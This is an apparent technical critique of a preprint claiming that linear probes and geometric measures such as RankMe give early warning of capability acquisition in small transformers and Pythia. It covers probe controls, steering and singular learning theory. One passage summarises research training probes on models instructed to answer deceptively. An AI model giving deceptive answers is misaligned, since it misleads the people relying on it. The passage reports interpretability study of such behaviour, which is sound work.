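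A logistic regression gives each token $i$ the score $u_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $u_i$ and $b_i$ are fitted parameters, and picks the token with the highest score. The model's output layer scores tokens in almost the same way, with $w_i \cdot h$. Both readouts are linear, so the probe has no extra computing power that would explain a higher accuracy.

The model uses one output layer for all eight tasks at all three levels, while each probe is trained on a single task. Billa's models also use the same matrix for the output layer and the input token embeddings, so the row that scores a 7 is also the vector that represents a 7 in the prompt. In the smallest model, a probe that distinguishes ten digits has 1,290 parameters, fitted to the correct answers of about 160 examples. A gap between probe and model therefore means that a readout fitted to one task does better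 than a readout shared by all of them.

Researchers can also read hidden states without fitting anything. The logit lens, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes, applies the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, and the results often already resemble next-token predictions. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's normal output, so anything a probe adds there comes from its fitted weights.

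### The gap just before acquisition

The revised version of Billa's preprint compares the two readouts at the last checkpoint before acquisition. These are three of the results for the smallest model at the middle level of difficulty:

| Task | Model (exact match) | Probe (per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Copy | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Parity | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Exact match is a stricter measure than the one used for the probe, so the probe's large apparent lead on all three tasks can't be judged until one column is converted to the other's measure.

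For addition, if every sum had three digits, each digit were one token and errors were independent, a probe that gets 75% of the tokens right would get $0.75^3 = 0.42$ of the answers entirely right. The model gets 0.43. Only 60% of the sums of two two-digit numbers have three digits, and the rest have two, which raises the probe's converted score to 0.48. If the probe must also predict a stop token after the last digit, the score drops to 0.36. The test portion has only 40 examples, or about 100 digits, so sampling error alone could move the 0.75 by about 0.08 in either direction, which would put the score for three-digit answers anywhere from 0.30 to 0.58. None of these values gives a reason to think that the probe can add better than the model.

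The model already solves 43% of the addition problems at this checkpoint, so "before acquisition" here means shortly before it crosses the 50% line, not before it can add at all.

The parity probe's score of 0.87 appears to come from guessing. The answer, ODD or EVEN, is spelled one letter at a time, and only the first letter depends on the bits. Given the correct first letter, the probe can predict the rest. If both answers are equally common and every letter counts, guessing only the first letter at random gets 3 of every 3.5 letters right, or 0.86. Including a stop token raises this to 0.89. The probe's score lies between the two, and the model's 0.49 is also what guessing would produce.

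Of the three cases, only copy still has a substantial gap. With five digits and independent errors, the probe's per-token accuracy of 0.81 corresponds to an exact-match score of $0.81^5 = 0.35$, against 0.00 for the model. The model's per-token accuracy would have to be below about 35% for its exact-match score to round to zero, assuming its errors are also independent. If it instead always got four digits right and the fifth wrong, it would score 80% per token and 0% by exact match, and the gap would vanish. Even if the gap is real, it gives little warning at this checkpoint. The smallest model acquires this level of copy at step 700, and the previous checkpoint is at step 600.

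A direct comparison would use the model's per-token accuracy at the same positions instead of its exact-match score. Billa already records the probability of each correct token, so this would take little extra work.

### Scores from untrained networks

Billa's earlier version reports how well the probes do at step 0, when the weights are still random, and how much they improve by the last checkpoint before acquisition. These are the values for the smallest model and for the largest of the five in that version, with 85 million parameters:

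| Task | Smallest, untrained | Gain before acquisition | Largest, untrained | Gain before acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.61 | +0.20 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Reverse | 0.59 | +0.15 | 0.69 | +0.06 |
| Compare | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Parity | 0.87 | +0.02 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.76 | +0.14 | 0.88 | +0.11 |
| Add | 0.47 | +0.18 | 0.54 | +0.11 |
| Modulo | 0.63 | +0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
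| Multiply | 0.39 | +0.20 | 0.52 | +0.09 |

Billa found that the probe's accuracy exceeds the model's before acquisition in every task and at every model size, and concluded that "hidden learning is universal". But a probe also outperforms the model when the network is untrained. A network with random weights can't add, yet a probe on its hidden states predicts about half of the answer tokens correctly. The probe's gain over its accuracy on the untrained network is therefore more informative than the gap between probe and model, and that gain ranges from clearly positive to zero.

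Some of the untrained score comes from tokens that are easy to guess. The spelling of GREATER is fixed after its first letter, and every three-digit sum of two two-digit numbers starts with a 1. The rest comes from random features. An untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector, and its layers mix these vectors without erasing them, so the hidden state still depends on the digits in the prompt, and a linear classifier can use some of that information. More dimensions give the classifier more features to use, and the mean untrained score on addition, modulo and multiplication rises from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest.

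The modulo results are a problem for Billa's interpretation of the probes as evidence that the collapse and recovery in RankMe reflect learning of the task. For addition and multiplication, the probes improve before acquisition at every model size. For modulo, the gains across the five sizes are 0.06, 0.04, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.00. Modulo has the most stable collapse floor, but its probes show the least early learning of any hard task. This fits the idea that models at the floor have mostly learned which remainders are common.

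The mean gain on these three tasks falls from 0.14 in the smallest model to 0.07 in the largest, though the second-largest has the lowest gain, 0.05. Billa attributes the decline to the fact that larger models start with higher scores, so they have less to gain, and learn faster, so there is less time before acquisition.

Billa repeated the probing at every layer. In the revised version, the gains are 3 to 11 times larger in deep layers than in shallow ones, and Billa takes this as support for the top-down account. The earlier version gives the gains underlying these ratios. For multiplication in the smallest model, the probe's gain is 0.06 after the first layer and 0.21 after the second. In a model with six layers, it is 0.12 after the first and 0.24 after the fifth.

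But almost any working transformer would show larger probe gains in its deeper layers, whatever order the layers learned in. After the first layer, the hidden state at the equals sign has been through only one attention step to collect the digits and one feed-forward network to process them. Later layers build on that result, so they contain more of the answer. The ratio of deep to shallow gains also becomes very large when the shallow gain is close to zero. For example, gains of 0.11 and 0.01 give a factor of 11. As with RankMe, showing that deep layers learned first would require comparing training steps and finding that the probe improves earlier in deep layers than in shallow ones.

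### Controls for a probe

Probing a network with random weights shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the architecture and inputs rather than from training. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this comparison using both the model at the start of training and separately created random networks. The paper adds a vector to a model's hidden states and tests whether a probe can recover information about it. In a model with 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy is 18.3% at step 0 and 76.9% after 8.4 billion training tokens, so most of the later accuracy depends on training. At some strengths of the added vector, though, the probe is more accurate at an early checkpoint than at the end of the first training stage. Because probe accuracy can fall during training, it is an unreliable measure of a model's progress.

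In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much the probe itself has learned, which a comparison with random networks doesn't measure. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

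The same control would work for some of Billa's tasks. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and there are 100 such pairs. One could assign a random digit to each pair and train a probe to predict it from the hidden state. The 160 training examples would cover about 80% of the pairs. If the probe predicted the random digits as accurately as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones would be due to its training data.

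The test inputs also have to be new to the probe, because a probe can memorize the labels of repeated prompts if the hidden state identifies the prompt. In Billa's experiment, the amount of repetition depends on the task. Level 2 parity uses six-bit strings, which have only 64 possible values, so 200 examples must contain many repeats. If Billa draws the examples uniformly at random, about 92% of the parity test examples also appear in the probe's training portion. The overlap is about 40% for level 2 of modulo, which has 313 possible prompts, and close to zero for five-digit copy.

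*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* avoids this overlap by drawing the training and test trials from separate pools of sentences. It fits each probe on 360 trials and tests it on 180 others. It also refits probes 199 times on shuffled training labels to see how often chance alone produces a comparable score.

Testing a probe on new inputs is still not enough if they share a superficial cue with the old ones, as probes for harmfulness in OLMo 3 7B show. Researchers collected prompts from seven harmful categories, such as violence and financial crime, and compared them with harmless instructions from another dataset. At each of 39 checkpoints, they used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a linear probe. They measured the chance that a harmful prompt would score higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Near initialisation, before the model had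 learned anything, the probes already reached around 0.9.

The researchers suspected that the probes were reacting to individual words. They had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning, and early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so other cues must have remained. The curve looked plausible only on test sets that pair each harmful prompt with a harmless version of the same structure, where scores started close to chance in the untrained model and rose over training. When the researchers changed the sentence structure of the harmless versions by paraphrasing them, the high early scores returned.

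It is unsurprising that a probe can detect vocabulary so early. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier can identify the input token from the hidden state with high accuracy in the earliest layers. Accuracy falls towards the middle of the network, partly recovers in later layers and drops again near the end. A probe can therefore easily separate two groups of prompts that use different words, whether or not the model represents harm.

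### Present, readable and used

The claim that a model has an answer internally can mean that the information is present in the hidden state, that a linear classifier can read it, or that the model uses it to produce its output.

In Billa's experiment, the prompt "ADD 23 45 =" already determines the answer. Any hidden state that differs from one prompt to the next therefore contains the answer, even in an untrained network, in the sense that a sufficiently powerful decoder could work it out. Training can change how much computation the decoder needs. A linear probe strictly limits that computation, so its accuracy measures whether the information is linearly readable. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear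 ones in several languages.

A probe may also decode information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this distinction with probes that Long and colleagues developed in 2025. They gave models factual statements with instructions to respond truthfully or deceptively, or with a neutral instruction, and trained probes to predict the output that the instruction called for. The probes succeeded in all three conditions, with the highest accuracy around the middle layers. But that accuracy alone can't establish that the model uses the direction the probe found, because a correlated feature might determine the response instead.

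Even a real gap between probe and output doesn't mean that the output layer has lost the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, prove this with a counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state equal $Z$. The output layer gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$, which is either −2 or −1. The model therefore always answers 0, which is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1, while a probe on the hidden state is always right. But the output layer has kept all the information too, since the score for answer 1 still depends on $Z$. Adding 1.5 to that score would make the model right every time.

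This suggests training a second classifier on the model's output scores and comparing it with the probe on the hidden states. Billa's experiment does not include this comparison. If both do equally well, the information has already passed through the output layer, and the model is only ranking the tokens wrongly.

### A lasting gap in Pythia

Researchers probed models across training before the current interest in emergence. In 2019, Saphra and Lopez followed the hidden states of a recurrent language model during training and found that information about parts of speech appears earlier than information about topics. Ravulapalli and Chadha probe Pythia checkpoints and also compare the probe results with the model's own answers.

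Their task tests whether a model can keep track of entity-task pairs. The prompt lists six entities, each with a one-word task, then some distracting words, and ends with a query for one entity's task. The pairs change from one trial to the next, so an entity's name gives no clue to its task. A model or probe that only identifies the six tasks in the prompt and picks one at random is right one time in six, or 17%. The answer is a single token, so exact match and per-token accuracy are the same, and the mismatch in Billa's comparison doesn't arise.

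Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 400 trials at each of four checkpoints and measured how often a probe was right when the model was wrong.

| Training step | Model's wrong answers (of 400) | Probe right on these | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 23% |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 23% |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 51% |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 83% |

This is better evidence than Billa's table that a probe can read information the model doesn't yet express in its answers. The share of the model's errors that the probe gets right starts a little above the guessing rate and ends far above it, and a preference for particular words can't explain the rise. Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which is a weakness because the rows don't all describe the same part of the model. But the probe's accuracy also rises when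 it stays at one middle layer throughout.

The gap doesn't work as an early warning here, though. Over the same period, the model's own accuracy rises only from 18% to 32%, and training ends before it reaches the 50% that counts as acquiring the task. The probe succeeded on half of the errors at step 32,000, but the model still hadn't acquired the task 111,000 steps later.

Probe accuracy also varies with model size. At a fixed middle layer, it rises during training and ends between 0.65 and 0.71 in the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In those with 160 million and 410 million, it shows no clear trend and stays near chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha's OLMo-2 results suggest a similar rise in the 1-billion and 13-billion models, but they treat these results as descriptive only because the code that produced the probes is missing from their release.

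The information isn't concentrated near the output, either. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last layer reaches about 38% accuracy, 2.3 times the guessing rate, and by the end of training a probe on the best layer is 32 percentage points more accurate. In Billa's small models, the largest gains are in the deep layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the difference they found shows only that the information is harder to read with a linear probe at the output, not that it disappears on the way there.

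They also compared a classifier trained on the last hidden state with one trained on the output scores of the 25 possible answers, testing both on prompts worded differently from the training prompts. On the questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the output-score classifier 18%, with no detectable difference in log loss. So there is no sign that the output layer discards information in the last hidden state. However, with only about 20 training examples per answer, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

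Both figures are also close to the 17% expected from guessing among the listed tasks. The much higher scores in the table come from other layers and a different set of trials, so the change in wording may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, a probe that works on one form of prompt may fail on another, and all of Billa's prompts for a given task have the same form.

The model's ranking of the answers improves before it answers correctly. The correct answer ranks second in 5% of the model's errors at step 1,000 and in 22% at step 143,000. The median difference between its score and the top-ranked answer's falls from 2.9 to 1.6. Like the log-probability that Billa records, these numbers come directly from the output, without a probe.

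### Testing for hidden ability by intervention

Researchers can test whether a model can use information by changing its hidden states and observing what it does. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each model received a vector that specified the colour and size of a circle. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue one.

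At first, the models responded to this new combination with images like those they were trained on. After more training, their output turned suddenly towards small blue circles. Park and colleagues found that a hidden capability appears at the same time as this turn. From then on, an intervention on the model's internal state makes it draw a small blue circle, even though the normal input still fails to. They conclude that the model first learns to change an attribute and then learns to link the input to that ability.

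Park and colleagues varied the contrast between the two colours and the difference between the two sizes. The models learned an attribute sooner when changing it altered the pixels more.

This is more convincing than a high probe score because the model itself has to generate the circle. The intervention also adds no information, since the input already specifies the colour and size. But the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the main experiments have two attributes. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general.

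In language models, the closest equivalent is the steering experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha. When the probe and the model disagree, they add a vector to the hidden state that points from the model's answer towards the probe's answer, with half the length of the hidden state itself. The remaining layers then run as usual. For comparison, they also push towards the correct answer, which they know, and in a random direction. These are the shares of wrong answers that each push corrects:

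| Model | Step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

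When a push towards the correct answer succeeds, it shows that the later layers respond to that direction, but not that the model already had the answer, because the push supplies it. In the smaller model, the later layers respond by step 8,000, when the probe's own choice corrects only 19% of the errors. The most likely explanation is that the later layers could already act on the right answer, but the hidden states don't yet identify it clearly enough for the probe to find it. This is the opposite of a model that has the answer but can't express it. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their saved totals can't settle this, because they don't record whether the probe chose the right target in each trial. In the larger model, the response to the correct direction is still growing between the same two checkpoints, so both the later layers' response and how clearly the hidden states identify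 the answer may be changing.

By the end of training, steering towards the probe's choice improves overall accuracy. Steering can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones, so the figures here cover all trials. At step 8,000, steering slightly lowers the smaller model's accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At step 143,000, it raises accuracy from 32% to 75% in the smaller model and from 32% to 60% in the larger one. Both final models would do poorly on a behavioural test of this task, but anyone with access to their hidden states and a few hundred labelled examples could make them much more accurate.

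## Whether the geometric change comes first

A geometric measure can give early warning only if it changes before the model acquires the capability. Billa counts an internal change as a precursor if it happens at an earlier training step than acquisition. The precursor rate is the share of task and model combinations in which this happens. In the revised version of the preprint, RankMe has a precursor rate of 100% on hard tasks, but almost any event in the first thousand steps would have the same rate.

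### Choosing the two steps

Whether an internal measure changes before accuracy does can depend on which step a researcher picks on each curve. In a hypothetical run, RankMe reaches its minimum at step 500, regains half of the lost dimensions by step 6,000 and peaks at step 20,000, while accuracy passes 10% at step 4,000 and 50% at step 8,000. The minimum comes before both accuracy thresholds, the halfway point falls between them, and the peak comes after both.

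In the revised version, Billa dates the geometric change to the step at which RankMe reaches its minimum during the collapse, and compares this with the acquisition step. The first version lists thirteen geometric quantities that Billa tried, including the step at which RankMe drops below half its initial value, the slope of its recovery and the step at which the local learning coefficient changes most. None of them preceded acquisition in more than 69% of cases across all model sizes. Those cases included easy tasks, which the models often learn during the collapse, so in larger models the two changes tend to coincide.

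### Five measures on the smallest model

Billa compares RankMe with four other measures. The last column below gives the revised version's results for hard tasks on the smallest model, and the times come from the first version.

| Measure | What it estimates | Time per checkpoint | Comes before acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | How many directions the hidden states vary along | 1 second | 8 of 8 |
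| Gradient effective rank | How many directions the gradients of single examples vary along | 85 seconds | 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | How complex the loss landscape is around the current weights | 11 seconds | No discrete event |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | How sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction | 30 seconds | 8 of 8 |
| Gradient covariance rank | How varied the gradients of training batches are | 15 seconds | 8 of 8 |

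The eight cases are probably addition, modulo and multiplication at three difficulty levels each, except the hardest level of multiplication, which the smallest model doesn't learn.

To calculate the gradient effective rank, Billa computes the gradient of the loss separately for 200 examples of a task. Each gradient is a vector with one entry per weight, and the 200 vectors form the rows of a matrix. Billa then applies RankMe's entropy formula to the squares of the matrix's singular values. A low effective rank means that most examples push the weights in similar directions.

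The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. This eigenvalue is a property of the whole model, so it can't distinguish between tasks when the model trains on all of them at once.

The gradient covariance rank has a different weakness. To save time, Billa computed it on only the first 50,000 weights, which belong mostly to the token embeddings and early layers. Those 50,000 weights are about 12% of the smallest model and 0.06% of the 85-million-parameter model.

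RankMe is by far the fastest measure to compute. It takes about three and a half minutes over the roughly 206 checkpoints of the smallest model, whereas the gradient effective rank takes almost five hours. Two other measures match RankMe's perfect score in the revised table, although Billa's text presents RankMe as the only reliable precursor. On this evidence, RankMe's advantages over those two are that it is faster and that Billa can compute it for one task at a time.

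### What a rate of 100% means

An event that always happens early will come before anything that always happens late, whether or not the two are related. The eight-out-of-eight result therefore shouldn't be compared to coin tosses, which would give it a probability of 1 in 256.

The RankMe minimum usually falls within the first 1,000 steps. On the three hard tasks at level 2, the earliest acquisition by any of the six models is at step 2,600, so the minimum precedes acquisition in all 18 cases, a precursor rate of 100%. Billa raises the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps of every run and then lowers it gradually. The end of this warm-up also has a precursor rate of 100% on these cases, even though it comes at the same step for every task and model and so can't contain information about when a model will learn to multiply.

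In the revised version's table comparing ways of dating acquisition, RankMe has a rate of 100% at three model sizes and 89%, or eight cases in nine, at two others. The share of the same acquisitions that come after step 1,000 is identical at each of the five sizes. The exceptions probably include the easiest level of modulo, which the largest model acquires by step 900, before the warm-up ends.

Billa's robustness checks don't rule out this explanation. The change in RankMe still comes first when the accuracy threshold is anywhere between 30% and 70%, and it comes first in all 54 cases across three random seeds. But when the two events are at least 1,600 steps apart, moving one of them by a few hundred steps can't reverse their order. New seeds don't test the explanation either if every run begins with a collapse. The checks show that the order is reproducible, but it would also be reproducible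 if the warm-up caused it.

The test covers only hard tasks, which take thousands of steps to learn. This restriction makes the result nearly inevitable, because it removes most of the cases where acquisition could have come first.

A useful precursor must also be less common when the model never acquires the capability. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $E$ is the internal event and $A$ is eventual acquisition, then

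$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which seeing the event should multiply the odds of acquisition. A precursor rate of 100% makes its numerator 1. If the event also occurs every time the model fails to learn the task, the denominator is also 1, and the odds don't change.

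Billa's main experiment offers almost no data on how often the collapse occurs without acquisition, because only 2 of the 144 combinations miss the acquisition criterion. The collapse is universal, so it presumably occurs in those two as well. A simple control would be to leave one task out of the training mix and still measure RankMe on its prompts. If RankMe fell to the same floor at about the same time, the collapse would be a general effect of early training. If RankMe fell only when the model trained on the task, the collapse would at least be specific to what the model is learning.

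Some studies of grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training data suddenly generalises long after reaching perfect training accuracy, include such comparisons. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) adds control runs without weight decay, compares the path of the weights with a random walk, and intervenes on training to test whether this changes when the model generalises.

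### How the method changed between versions

The first version of Billa's preprint also reported that RankMe leads on hard tasks, but it measured the lead in a different way. Instead of comparing two steps, Billa used lagged cross-correlation:

1. Take the change in RankMe from each checkpoint to the next, and do the same for accuracy.
2. Shift one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction.
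3. Compute the correlation at each shift and find the one where it is strongest.
4. Count RankMe as a precursor if that correlation is above 0.3 in absolute value and RankMe is the earlier series at that shift.

By this measure, the geometric change came first in 100% of cases on hard tasks in the two smallest models and 75% in the next two. In the smallest model, the median lead across tasks was about 700 steps.

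The two methods measure different leads. Early in training, 20 checkpoints span 2,000 steps. According to the first version, the smallest model learns level 2 of addition at step 6,000, and RankMe collapses within the first 200 steps. These events are 58 checkpoints apart, too far for cross-correlation to match them. It must have matched other changes, such as small gains in accuracy soon after the collapse, or later movements in RankMe close to acquisition. Those later movements would be a more useful warning than the collapse minimum because their relation to acquisition could differ from task to task, but the reported rates don't show which of the two was matched.

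Another problem is that cross-correlation treats all checkpoints as equally spaced, although they are 20 times further apart late in the run than early on. Billa corrected for this by interpolation for Pythia, but the first version mentions no such correction for the small models. A high precursor rate can also arise by chance. Of the 41 possible shifts, 20 put the geometric measure first, so a measure that passed the correlation threshold by chance would count as a precursor about half the time. The precursor rate for the gradient covariance rank in the first version is also about 50%.

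Two of the rates also cannot both be correct. For the model with 25 million parameters, the first version gives 75% on hard tasks and 25% on all tasks. Four of the eight tasks were hard, and 75% of four is three tasks, which is already 37.5% of the total.

The ranking of the other measures changed with the method. The top Hessian eigenvalue rose from 17% to eight out of eight, while the gradient effective rank fell from 62% to three out of eight. This may be partly because the first ranking mixed different models. An appendix links the 17% to Hessian calculations on two Pythia models, and the list of computing requirements has Hessian and gradient covariance entries only for Pythia. However, the chart of precursor rates is labelled as showing the smallest of Billa's own models.

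Billa also raised the accuracy required for acquisition to 50%. The first version required only 10%, for five consecutive checkpoints, because random guessing was supposed to score below 1%. This isn't true of the easiest level of modulo, where the divisors are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A model that always answers 0 is right about 29% of the time, so it passes the 10% threshold without doing any arithmetic. This probably explains why the first version reported that every model learned the task by step 200. Under the 50% threshold, the smallest model needs 3,200 steps, which is more believable.

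The new rule can't explain the large shift in the dates for sort at levels 2 and 3. On the smallest model, the level 2 date moved from step 9,000 in the first version to step 1,100 in the revised one, even though the accuracy threshold rose from 10% to 50%. According to the first version, raising the threshold to 50% moves the dates of hard tasks by less than 15%, but this date moved by 88%. A different run or a corrected error is a more likely cause.

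This change affects the precursor rate because sort was one of the four hard tasks in the first version and is an easy one in the revision. The earlier range of 75 to 100% and the later 100% are based on different task sets, acquisition dates and geometric events, so the rise does not show that the evidence has become stronger.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC, which has no discrete event in Billa's revised comparison, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. It measures how quickly the region of good settings shrinks as the maximum allowed loss is lowered.

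Let $w^*$ be a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\, \varepsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in the examples below. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, because the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give several cases with three weights where the exact value is known.

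| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Shrinkage of the volume when $\varepsilon$ falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$ | 3/2 | 1,000-fold |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ (the third weight has no effect) | 1 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ | 1 | 100-fold |

Each weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds one half to the local learning coefficient (LLC), each with a quartic effect adds one quarter, and an unused weight adds nothing. Multiplying any of the terms by a constant greater than one makes the loss steeper, which the Hessian measures, but leaves the LLC unchanged.

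Nobody can compute this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint's weights $w^*$, a sampler takes many small random steps. The gradient pulls it towards lower loss, and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ keeps it close to where it started. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*) \right)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler responds to it. If the average loss during the walk is hardly higher than at the start, there are many good settings nearby and the estimate is low.

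The choice of $\gamma$ can change what the estimate measures. Along a direction in which the loss is $\tfrac{a}{2}x^2$ at distance $x$ from the checkpoint, the expected contribution is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a + \gamma}$$

When the penalty is weak, each quadratic direction contributes close to one half to the estimate, which matches the theory. When it is very strong, each contributes roughly $n\beta a / 2\gamma$, which is proportional to the curvature $a$, so the estimate behaves like a rescaled sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

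Billa set $\gamma$ to 10,000, while Hoogland and colleagues used 100 and 300 for their language models. For the same $n\beta$, a direction would have to be 33 to 100 times as curved in Billa's setting to contribute as much. Billa's repeated estimates varied by less than 5%, so the sampler is consistent, but it may still be estimating the wrong quantity.

Strictly, the theory also applies only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that their estimates stay stable throughout training if the penalty is strong enough. This is a practical reason to use a large $\gamma$, although doing so brings the estimate closer to a measure of curvature.

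In Billa's first version, the LLC changed at the same checkpoint as accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of task and level on the smallest model, and after accuracy in the other. Billa did find that harder tasks have a higher LLC. He also tested whether half the gradient effective rank could replace the LLC, as the theory suggests for simple minima. The two roughly agreed at the end of training for three of four tasks, but their correlation over the whole run was 0.32. By Billa's timings, the effective rank also took about eight times as long to compute as the LLC.

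### Does the LLC lead behaviour?

Billa contrasted this synchrony with the work of Hoogland and colleagues. In the first version of the paper, Billa wrote that they had found that LLC transitions precede behavioural changes in GPT-2, but changed this description in the revised version. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the changes coincide, and they studied much smaller models than GPT-2. They used a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward networks, and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns to fit a linear function from examples in its prompt.

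They estimated the LLC throughout training and looked for plateaus, where the curve is briefly flat. These plateaus divide the run into stages, and the researchers then checked what the model learned in each one. The language model went through five:

| Training steps | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
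| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads learn to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads complete a circuit for continuing repeated sequences, and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The LLC and the model's behaviour change within the same stage, so the division into stages doesn't show which changes first. The stages would also be hard to use as a warning, because Hoogland and colleagues smooth the completed curve before they look for plateaus, and a plateau can be recognised only after the curve starts to move again. The direction of change isn't consistent either, since the LLC falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500 even though the model is building part of a new circuit.

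One result shows an internal change before a behavioural one. During the second stage, the attention heads that will later form the circuit begin to read from and write to the same directions in the hidden state, with no measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. In-context learning improves only in the fourth stage, at least 2,000 steps after the second stage ends. But the early signal comes from a score for how strongly pairs of heads interact, not from the LLC, and the researchers identified the relevant heads by the roles they later took on.

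Singular learning theory gives little reason to expect the LLC to lead. For a region of weights around a minimum, it defines a free energy, which to a first approximation is

$$F_n = n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Bayesian inference favours the region with the lowest free energy, $F_n$. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 40. With 1,000 examples, the first region is favoured because its free energy is about 569, compared with 726 for the second. With 10,000 examples, the second is favoured, at about 4,868 compared with 5,092. When the favoured region changes, the loss falls and the LLC rises at the same time. The theory describes the effect of adding more examples, which is different from the effect of training for longer.

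In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit and apply the theory to grokking on a fixed dataset. If two regions both fit the training data, their losses are nearly equal, so the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high LLC to a generalising region with a low one.

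Their experiment trains a two-layer network, with squared activations and no attention, to add numbers modulo 53. The network trains on 40% of the possible pairs and soon fits nearly all of these, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. The LLC, computed from the training pairs alone, peaks before this rise and declines as the network generalises.

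Cullen and colleagues conclude that the LLC tracks the onset of generalisation. The LLC peaks before generalisation and declines during it, so only the peak could be a precursor. The peak is a better candidate than Billa's collapse minimum because it comes after the network has memorised the data, close to generalisation. But the published curves are averages over 100 random seeds, so they don't establish that the peak comes first in every run. An estimate of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues also peaks before generalisation, so the signal isn't unique to the LLC. The two diverge only after accuracy has levelled off, when the LLC continues to fall and the Hessian estimate rises.

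The paper's formulas don't by themselves explain the decline. For a network with 1,024 hidden units and numbers modulo 53, they give an LLC of at most 27,136 for a memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising solution, which would imply a rise instead. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second layer's weights. Cullen and colleagues call the generalising value a reference that real solutions may fall below. By the same formula, a generalising solution's LLC would be below the memorising limit only if the trained network effectively used about a third of its hidden units or fewer.

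Their result may not carry over to Billa's models, because those models have no fixed training set to memorise first. If the LLC peak marks the end of memorisation, they may have no such peak.

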